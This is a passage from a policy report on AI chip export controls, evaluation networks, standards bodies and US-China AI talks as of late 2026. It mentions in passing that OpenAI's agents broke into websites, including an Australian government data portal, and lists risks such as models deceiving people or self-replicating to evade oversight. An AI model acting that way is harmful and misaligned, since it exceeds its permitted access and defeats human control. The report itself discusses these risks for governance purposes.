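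The White House said that the rule followed ten months of engagement with Congress, industry and "foreign allies and partners". Other governments had a 120-day comment period, which ended in May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

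In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule. The draft tied access to chips to investment in the United States, which the Diffusion Rule had never required, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. This matters to poorer countries because a company in Nairobi might meet a security standard by guarding its data centre well, but Kenya can't compete with the Gulf states at financing data centres in Texas. The department withdrew the draft before publishing it, so foreign governments never had a formal chance to comment.

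### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the eventual replacement, an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, on 16 November 2026 (the press release is dated 15 November). The rule was meant to close a gap left by BIS's own advice. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS had taken the view that renting out computing power was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not import H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia. If the purpose of the controls is to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, blocking shipments while allowing rentals makes little sense.

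Under the main requirement, which applies worldwide, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if it knows the centre will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of the 22 embargoed countries. The limit is low, since 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations on the same assumptions as before. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule allowed orders more than twice as large without a licence.

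Only the computing power that restricted companies can use counts towards the limit, but BIS adds it up across data centres that work as a single system. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers in Mumbai and 300 in Nairobi. Separately, the sites provide about 7.9 million and 4.7 million TPP, both under the limit. If the operator links them to share work, the total of about 12.7 million exceeds the limit and the requirement covers both sites.

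Suppliers also have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the requirement also covers a data centre with a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A Kenyan start-up with a client in Shenzhen could therefore create a licensing problem for the Nairobi data centre it rents from, if it uses enough chips.

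Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS has not defined the phrase for this purpose, though lawyers assume it means something close to the 12 million limit. BIS will judge applications case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not explained which factors it will weigh, or what happens to a data centre whose licence has not arrived by the deadline. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

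Under a separate rule, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for and even if the buyer has no Chinese connections. But if the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary, the supplier only has to file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta without this licence, while its Indonesian competitor needs one. The rule for restricted customers has no such exception, so the American company would still need a licence to serve large Chinese clients.

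The table compares where different countries stood under the two rules.

| Country | Under the Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Since 19 November 2026, for ordinary orders |
|---|---|---|
| France, Japan | No cap | No licence based on destination |
| India, Kenya | Capped | No licence based on destination |
| Kazakhstan | Capped | Licence, with approval presumed |
| United Arab Emirates | Capped | Licence, with approval presumed; none for transactions limited to approved organisations |
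| Brazil, Indonesia | Capped | Licence, except for American-owned recipients |
| China | Denial presumed | Denial presumed, except for some less powerful chips |

The new rule is lighter for much of the world than the old one would have been. About 45 countries now need licences for ordinary orders, up from about 40, whereas the Diffusion Rule set a worldwide requirement with exceptions. India and Kenya no longer face the cap it would have imposed, but the United States could add them to the list without any foreign government's agreement. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

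*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which BIS published in January, moved some chip exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Yet ten months later, BIS imposed a new licence requirement on Brazil because chips sent there might end up in China.

The November rule also removed the unenforced control on model weights. To stop a model's export now, Washington would have to write a new rule or send a company another letter like the ones Anthropic received in June.

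### Why these five countries

BIS says the five present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sold to buyers there may end up with users who could not have bought them directly. The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia that the US government has reportedly wanted to blacklist. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule came days after a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to the company. Malaysian agencies are examining Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Washington has also blacklisted several firms in South-East Asia, including three that it described as Malaysian, though Malaysia says only two of them are.

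These are allegations and investigations concerning South-East Asia, and they give no reason for including Brazil. They are also separate from the rental business. BIS's published advice had allowed a Malaysian data centre to rent to many Chinese tenants, and those tenants may never have moved a chip across a border. Large rentals to Chinese companies are a good reason for the worldwide limit on access, but they are not evidence of smuggling, and only smuggling would justify requiring a licence for the São Paulo hospital.

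Two days after the rule's release, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had not yet seen documents showing that data centre tenants had traded the chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. Officials would check customs records to find out whether anyone had re-exported them. But he did not challenge Washington's right to set the conditions: "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip."

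A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, also promised to comply. He said that Malaysia had not approved the shipments, and he played down the damage, since Western companies run most of the country's largest data centres. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* also gives an estimate from CIMB, a Malaysian bank. In its worst case, six months of disruption and the postponement of a quarter of construction would lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That is a tolerable loss for an economy growing at about 5% a year. But data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and many would have little purpose without American chips.

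Malaysia is now writing American categories into its own rules. Johari had announced on 12 November, before the BIS rule appeared, that data centres would have to disclose how many AI chips they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that he later said the duty will cover only chips "subject to US export controls". If BIS changes its list, it will change what Malaysian companies must tell their own government. Compliance may be hard because many operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and those that only rent out space and power may not know who uses the machines. BIS nevertheless treats missing information as a warning sign.

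### What part the five had

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the press release from BIS (2026). WilmerHale takes that unusual wording as a sign that American agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. The Biden White House made a statement about foreign governments in January 2025, but there is no comparable statement for this rule. Malaysia's behaviour suggests that it had not seen the text. On 18 November Johari was asking the US embassy for official details of the licensing requirements, and his ministry delayed a notice to its own operators because it was still waiting for clarification.

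The extra requirements that Malaysia introduced in July for the export and transit of American AI chips show that it knew Washington was worried. But knowing this was not the same as seeing a draft of the rule. On the four levels of participation, Malaysia was only informed before publication, and it has since been trying to be consulted. One of Johari's requests, that Washington tell Malaysia which companies intended to bring chips into the country, would only have made it better informed.

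An American official could fairly argue against circulating the rule's date or exact limits in advance, because buyers would rush to import chips before it took effect. That argument is less convincing as a reason to withhold from a government the evidence against companies on its own territory, since Washington needs that government's customs officers and police to stop the smuggling.

### Sixty days to comment

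Every foreign government can formally comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, when the public comment period ends. Anyone may comment, so Brazil and Indonesia can do so on the same terms as Nvidia. But the rule is already in force. American law exempts export controls from the usual duty to take comments before a rule takes effect, and BIS has repeatedly issued its chip rules first and asked for views afterwards. The October 2022 controls were interim, and so were the two rules that followed a year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Both included another request for comments.

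Comments can change how companies comply. In January 2025 BIS revised its rules "in response to requests from the public", according to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Chipmakers and packaging companies got the clearer procedures they had wanted for checking their customers. The November 2026 rule partly undid that gain by narrowing the ways a factory can show that a chip falls outside the strictest controls. Holland & Knight warns that chip designers in Israel and elsewhere face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them by name.

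Cases in which comments changed a country's rank are much harder to find. BIS (2025) recorded 67 comments on the Diffusion Rule, which affected every country. The administration abandoned enforcement in the month the comment period closed, but by then a new president had taken office and allied governments had protested directly, so nobody can tell how much the comments contributed. The Emirates improved their position in July 2026 through a separate BIS rule written for them alone.

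That record suggests that Brazil or Indonesia should use the 60 days to submit comments asking BIS to define "significant volume", or to exempt small orders from universities and hospitals, because BIS has granted similar requests. To leave the list altogether, either country will probably need to negotiate with the White House. Affected companies may also be able to challenge the rule in court. BIS had backed a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule.

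### Pax Silica

Washington also sorts countries by inviting some into Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2026, and India in February. In November, shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners, including India, signed a further declaration.

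A state joins by signing the founding declaration at Washington's invitation. The declaration is a political statement about trusted suppliers and the protection of sensitive technology, not a treaty. Members that joined in 2026 signed a text that others had settled the year before. The first signatories may have influenced the wording, but none of them gained a vote on American export rules. India decides whether to sign, but membership gives it at most a better chance of being consulted on the content of the chip rules.

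Membership has not protected states from those rules either. Singapore signed at the start, and eleven months later BIS put it on the list of five. Israel also signed early, and its chip designers are among those facing disruption. Kazakhstan, which has joined both Pax Silica and China's new AI organisation, still needs licences for its chips. India doesn't need them for ordinary orders, but that is because of its place in BIS's older country groups, which it held long before it signed.

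## The view that states able to test models should write the standards

Under Pax Silica, Washington settles the text and then invites other governments to sign. Another view is that the governments able to test frontier models should draft the standards together, with other states joining as they build their own testing bodies. Supporters argue that an evaluation standard has to specify details such as how hard testers should work to draw out a model's best performance, and that officials who have never run a test are badly placed to choose them. They also argue that ten governments can agree on a text, and revise it, faster than a hundred can.

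The advantage of this approach over the American position is that several governments must agree before a method becomes standard. But states that cannot yet test models would need to be patient, since they may have to apply standards that others wrote while they were still hiring staff. Governments have been trying something close to this approach since 2023, so it can be judged partly on its record.

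### The Seoul promise on thresholds

Governments first tried to write thresholds together at the AI summits, which Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, 28 governments and the European Union signed the Bletchley declaration. The signatories included Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Kenya, but not Kazakhstan.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, had a smaller guest list on its first day than on its second. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and agreed to connect their safety institutes. The ten were the United States and nine countries close to it: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries, including India, Indonesia and Kenya, and the EU agreed a longer text. Brazil did not sign it,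 and neither did China, though Chinese officials joined the discussions.

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. Their examples were helping non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, about nine months later, in Paris in February 2025.

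The UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own wording was weaker, because they did not call the thresholds "shared" and described the proposals only as an "ambition". So a government that later published its own threshold could claim to have kept its word.

The promise seems to have lapsed. France gave the Paris summit a broader agenda that included jobs and energy use, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. No group of governments appears to have published a proposal on thresholds in time for the summit. Governments had another chance on 9 November 2026, when Macron gathered leaders and AI companies in Paris to sign a new declaration. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Dutch foreign ministry, contains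 no threshold. It lists the earlier efforts it builds on, including the commitments that companies made in Seoul, but leaves out the promise that ministers made there a day later.

One reason may be that the ministers in Seoul gave nobody the job of drafting the thresholds and set up no secretariat to follow up on them. They did assign the work on testing guidelines to their safety institutes, which completed a first set in July 2026. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 probably didn't help, but the other signatories could have continued without the United States.

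The lapse of the promise hurt non-partner states more than it hurt Britain or Japan. The promise would have given India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda a part in drafting thresholds, which neither the company frameworks nor the American orders offer them. After it lapsed, they were again only informed about thresholds that others set. The promise did not cover Brazil and Kazakhstan, which had not signed.

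The summits still give some states an advisory role in the science. The 30 nations that Britain invited to Bletchley can each nominate an adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* lists professors from Brazil and Chile among the advisers, who comment on the content but do not control it. The second edition came out in February 2026, shortly before India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi. More than 100 experts worked on it, according to the Office of the Chair's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

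António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the New Delhi summit, "Science can inform us, but humans must decide" (Voice&Data, *UN chief calls for science-based global AI governance*, 2026). India had an advantage as host, because the host government usually prepares a summit's agenda and the first draft of its text. Switzerland will have the same advantage at the next summit, planned for Geneva in June 2027.

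### The network of safety institutes

The institutes have done more than the ministers. Their network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. At a meeting in December 2025, it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became its coordinator at that meeting, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, reported that members wanted the new name to reflect a change of priorities. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

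The network's points of consensus, published in February 2026, are sensible and modest. Britain's member, the AI Security Institute (AISI), summarised them in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that testers should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report the uncertainty in their results. Testers should also check how a model performs in different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. Members had not agreed on how much information testers should share, or on whether every test should start from a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm.

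AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a fuller guidance document that followed in July. The network wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators, who belong to neither the developer nor the customer. It explains how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable between laboratories, and draw out a model's abilities over repeated attempts, as well as what records to keep. Someone following it would report a margin of error alongside Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 runs of the British network attack, but the published guidance would not help a government decide whether 3 successes are too many.

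The network reached its first points of consensus 15 months after its founding meeting and issued its guidance after 20 months, which is quick for an international body. But these were the easier subjects, and the network has not yet had to agree on anything that would require a member to restrict one of its own companies.

American officials have stayed in the network under Trump but no longer lead it. The Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the points of consensus in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and the July guidance builds on a NIST document, AI 800-2. The US Treasury secretary attended Macron's meeting in November, according to a report from Paraguay, ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*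 (2026). But neither the United States nor China signed the declaration, as Scott (2026) noted in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The administration seems willing to standardise how governments measure models, provided that each government decides for itself what to do about the results.

China has never been a member, although it has state-backed bodies that test models. Of the ten members, only Kenya is clearly not a close American partner. Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration of 15 November 2026, according to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026). Canada, France and most other EU states are NATO allies. Singapore is the one member whose closeness to America is in doubt, because its buyers now need licences for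 advanced American chips.

Kenya's seat in the network lets it help draft evaluation methods, which is unusual for an African state in frontier AI governance, but it is harder to tell how much it drafts. Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper with the July guidance, on testing whole AI systems, what testers should disclose and how to set priorities when money is short. AISI mentions no Kenyan paper. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kazakhstan are outside the network and learn of its work when it publishes.

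### Core, associate and observer members

Researchers proposed two ways of organising this work in 2024, before the network had met. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed tiered membership in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

Countries with an established safety institute, or an equivalent body, would be core members. They would vote on the network's decisions, lead its working groups and see everything that members share. In return, they would host meetings and help run the network, and they would need strong cybersecurity to protect the shared material.

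Countries just beginning work on AI safety would be associate members. They could join working groups, use some of the shared resources and observe decision-making, but they could not vote. Adan and colleagues also suggest this tier for a state with serious testing capacity that core members do not trust, and they have China in mind. Britain did something similar at Bletchley when it invited Chinese officials to some sessions but not others.

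Observer members would include other governments, international organisations, universities and AI companies. They could offer expertise to particular projects but would have no formal role in decisions. Individual Chinese institutions could join as observers if the Chinese government could not, and Adan and colleagues name the Shanghai AI laboratory among the candidates.

A small secretariat would have permanent staff from the countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, and one to three temporary places for other core members. Joint funding would help poorer members take part in working groups. Companies would continue to give unreleased models to individual institutes rather than to the whole network, because the information is sensitive and some members might not keep it safe.

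In terms of the four levels, core members decide, associates draft and observers are consulted. That would be an improvement for Brazil or Indonesia, which are now only informed. Kenya might lose, because it now belongs to a loose group of ten with no formal ranks, and a strict test of whether it has an established institute could make it an associate. Adan and colleagues also do not specify how many staff, or what kind of test, would make an associate a core member, so the existing core would have to judge each case.

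They would leave the question of how much risk is acceptable outside the network, because they consider it "more normative than empirical". That is a sensible limit, and a network that kept to it could hardly impose its members' values on anyone. But later in the paper they hope the network will build shared expectations about "appropriate safety thresholds", and it is difficult to see how testers could agree on those without agreeing on acceptable risk. If the network did decide how much risk is acceptable, only its core members would have a vote.

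### Three memberships compared

The policy brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that might write standards. It rates each group on responsiveness, which means keeping up with the technology; legitimacy, which depends on broad participation and on whether the countries concerned endorse the result; and expertise, which means enough technical knowledge to write a usable standard.

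| Who writes the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work internally |

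The ratings are the brief's own judgements, and some are debatable. For instance, the brief rates an agreement between the United States and China as medium for legitimacy, even though, by its own account, the agreement would mostly exclude industry, civil society and the developing world. The three groups could also work in parallel, each on the standards that suit it.

The top row of the table gives safety thresholds to the group with the lowest legitimacy. The brief argues that like-minded countries can agree on a threshold more easily because they have similar values and appetites for risk. That is probably true, and it is a reason for the eleven to set a threshold for themselves, but it does not follow that Indonesia should have to accept that threshold. The brief nevertheless expects other countries to copy the institutes' standards, an outcome it calls "the AISI effect", and suggests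 that the group could later submit them to the ISO/IEC committee to become international standards.

The two designs disagree on who should decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the question that matters most to non-partner states. Adan and colleagues would at least try to keep that decision away from the testers, whereas the brief would have the institutes themselves agree on common safety thresholds. The argument from expertise supports Adan and colleagues, because skill in testing models gives nobody special authority over how much danger a society should accept.

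### One vote each at ISO and IEC

A forum with wider membership already exists in SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each country has one representative, normally its national standards body. In August 2024 the subcommittee had 39 participating members, each with one vote, and 26 observing members, which can comment on drafts. Brazil, India and China all take an active part. They help draft the standards and vote on them, and on paper their votes count as much as the American one. A national standards body that is a full member of ISO can participate without waiting for an invitation, which it would need for the network or a summit.

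The subcommittee works on projects its members propose. Once enough members support one, their experts draft a text in a working group, and the national bodies comment and vote on successive versions. The experts are supposed to look for technical agreement and leave national interests aside. ISO usually estimates about three years from proposal to publication, so a standard proposed during the Bletchley summit would be due around the end of 2026. Committees normally revise a standard every five years, though they can start sooner. Developers can release and replace several generations of frontier models in that time.

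By August 2024 SC 42 had published 31 standards and had 35 in development, on subjects such as terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* notes that this work concerned AI in general, not the safety of frontier models. None of the work it describes sets a level of dangerous capability. The best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. It requires the organisation to assess risks but allows it to choose its own criteria for accepting them. A frontier developer could therefore comply with the standard whether its threshold for biological weapons was strict or lax.

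Countries with equal votes can also have unequal influence. National standards bodies cover many fields and know little about frontier AI, so they depend on outside experts, many of whom work for companies. A country with a large AI industry can fill its delegation more easily than Kenya can. The brief recommends that safety institutes advise their national bodies, which would bring in public expertise but would favour the countries that have institutes. Most of the standards also cost money to read, which is a more serious obstacle for a small firm in Nairobi than for a developer in California. Although the standards are voluntary, a regulator can make one compulsory by referring to it in law.

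The G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) offer much less. Under the G7's Hiroshima Process, developers can choose to answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes their answers. The process sets no capability threshold, since each developer describes its own practices. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Kazakhstan do not belong to the G7, but they can read the answers, as anyone can.

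### Joining after the text is written

States that build institutes later will find the standards already finished. Suppose Indonesia opens a well-staffed institute in 2029. By then the network's guidance, which began with an American document, may have become an ISO standard. Companies will have designed their tests around it, auditors will have trained on it, and other countries' regulators will have cited it. Indonesia could still propose changes and vote on them, but adopting them would require all three groups to redo work.

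Supporters of the institutes can answer that every standard in this field soon needs revision. The network will next work on testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and a state that joined in 2027 could help write that guidance from the start. Waiting for every state to be ready would leave evaluators without a common method while models improve. Late members also benefit from early members' years of trial and error without having to repeat them. To limit the expense of building institutes, Adan and colleagues suggest that several countries could share a regional one.

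This is a good answer for methods, as long as new members really can join. Kenya was a founding member, so a country does not need a frontier laboratory to get in. But the network had the same ten members in July 2026 as in November 2024, although the US government had called them its "initial" members. India announced a safety institute in January 2025 and hosted the network's members at the New Delhi summit a year later, yet it was still not on the list. India may not have asked to join. Even so, the promise is that states can join once they build an institute, and no new state has joined yet.

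Some expertise is also found in places without institutes. Testers in Nairobi and Jakarta are better placed than testers in London to find out whether safeguards that work in English fail in Swahili or Indonesian. The network's members agree that language matters, and a wider membership would make the standards on it better as well as fairer.

The November declaration in Paris moves slightly in that direction. Nine governments signed it: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and they want the network to make its methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions. They will also publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository, so outsiders should at least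 be better informed.

Safety standards under the declaration would still be those "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A state with little capacity to test frontier models, such as Sierra Leone, would probably recognise standards set by others. The declaration is open to new signatories, but Kenya or Brazil would be signing a text that others wrote. Scott adds that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

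Britain may try to widen the discussion in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to put AI at the forefront of that presidency, and his government hopes to advance international standards. Brazil, India and Indonesia could be consulted or even help with the drafting because they are G20 members, unlike Kenya and Kazakhstan.

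The Geneva summit could be more useful to Kenya. Switzerland, the host, signed the ministers' statement in Seoul along with Kenya, India and Indonesia, and it could put the overdue work on thresholds back on the agenda. The institutes would keep writing the test methods, and the ministers would consider how much risk is acceptable, this time with a named group to draft the proposals and a date for publishing them. Brazil and Kazakhstan would need an invitation.

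## The view that Washington and Beijing must agree first

China has never belonged to the network of safety institutes, and neither China nor the United States signed the Paris declaration in November. One response is that other governments are working in the wrong order, and that Washington and Beijing should first agree on a few common rules, which everyone else can join afterwards.

This view rests on the fact that American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, including six of the seven that Sexton counted in May 2026. A threshold would not cover most of the leading models if Washington rejected it. If Beijing did, American restraint may only delay the release of dangerous capabilities. The US government estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind. If that is right and American laboratories withheld every model that could shut down a power grid, a Chinese laboratory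 might release an equivalent within a year, quite possibly with open weights.

Two governments can also agree on a text faster than ten can, at least while they are on good terms. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI, and by late September they had announced one, along with a channel for reporting incidents. The institutes' network took 15 months to publish its first points of consensus. But if the two governments fall out, there is no other party to continue the work. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two countries held an official dialogue in May 2024 and then went more than two years without another. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants practical cooperation to continue alongside the competition.

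A threshold needs the consent of Washington and Beijing because of who builds the models, but it doesn't follow that only those two governments should write it.

### What the two governments have agreed

After the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrow first aim. He said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman was vaguer. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he confirmed a dialogue between "two leading AI powers" but did not mention a protocol.

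China had suggested that Bessent and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, lead the talks. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reported that expectations were low, partly because neither man's ministry specialises in AI. The National Security Council and the State Department had led the American side of the earlier dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

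Xi's visit to Washington in September produced two commitments. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next exchange was to take place by November. The Chinese foreign ministry announced both commitments in nearly the same words, but used "AI" instead of "SI". The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed on Trump's term. The ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

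What the two governments left undefined matters more than the name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington could assure Beijing that a similar intrusion into Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A direct line between the two governments would help, but only after something had gone wrong, whereas a capability threshold is supposed to stop a dangerous model before its release.

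Bessent came closer to discussing thresholds in a New York speech on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If that happened, American and Chinese officials might at least learn whether their tests measured the same thing. Each government would still choose its own tests and decide how to respond to the results.

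Of the four levels of participation, the United States and China have so far promised each other only information. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Kazakhstan have no right even to that information and learn only what the two governments choose to announce.

### What happened in Shenzhen, and what to expect in Miami

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, they agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. In its one sentence on AI, Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel, the exchange of testing practices or any threshold.

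American officials claimed more, but they did so orally and after the talks. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That would be valuable if it held, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Such an agreement would also cover only military use of AI, and would not affect which models a company may release.

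The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for the technology. He did not say what the guardrails would contain, or when or how the two would create them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A day earlier, he had told the APEC leaders that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology. The two statements are compatible if he objects to rules that many states write but not to rules that he and Xi write.

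The Shenzhen meeting produced no published text on testing or thresholds. Even the incident channel seems to be at an early stage. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement in principle to explore a mechanism, which is weaker than the September promise to establish one. Neither government appears to have announced that its officials exchanged any testing methods.

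The next opportunity is the G20 summit, to be held on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Doral (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). The American presidency's three priorities are cutting regulation, securing energy supplies and promoting innovation in AI and other new technologies (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *G20*, 2026). They do not include common safety rules. In September, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026).

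The G20 as a group is therefore unlikely to take up a capability threshold. Trump and Xi might, because they plan to meet on the sidelines, but their trade truce expires on 10 January and discussing it may fill most of the meeting. Brazil, India and Indonesia, as members, can raise the subject in the full session, but they will have no part in the private meeting, and neither will Kenya or Kazakhstan.

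### What each side could bring to a common threshold

If the two governments tried to write a threshold, they would start from very different documents. The American one, Executive Order 14409, covers only cyber attack, and its threshold is secret. The main Chinese candidates are public and broader. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote one framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote another.

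*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished in July, identifies four dangers that worry both governments. The table compares how the American order, the American companies' own frameworks and the Shanghai laboratory's 2025 assessment treat them.

| Danger | Executive Order 14409 | American company frameworks | Shanghai laboratory |
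|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Covered | Most cover it | Covered |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not covered | Most cover biological weapons | Covered |
| Persuasion and manipulation on a large scale | Not covered | Google DeepMind covers it | Covered |
| Loss of human control | Not covered | Most cover the automation of AI research | Covers deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research |

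Cyber attack may be the worst danger to start with, even though it is the only one in every column. Sharing a cyber test means sharing working attacks, and each government suspects the other of wanting to use them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on the day Bessent praised the military understanding, he also said people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyber attacks. Trump had said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" to China while the United States was ahead (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

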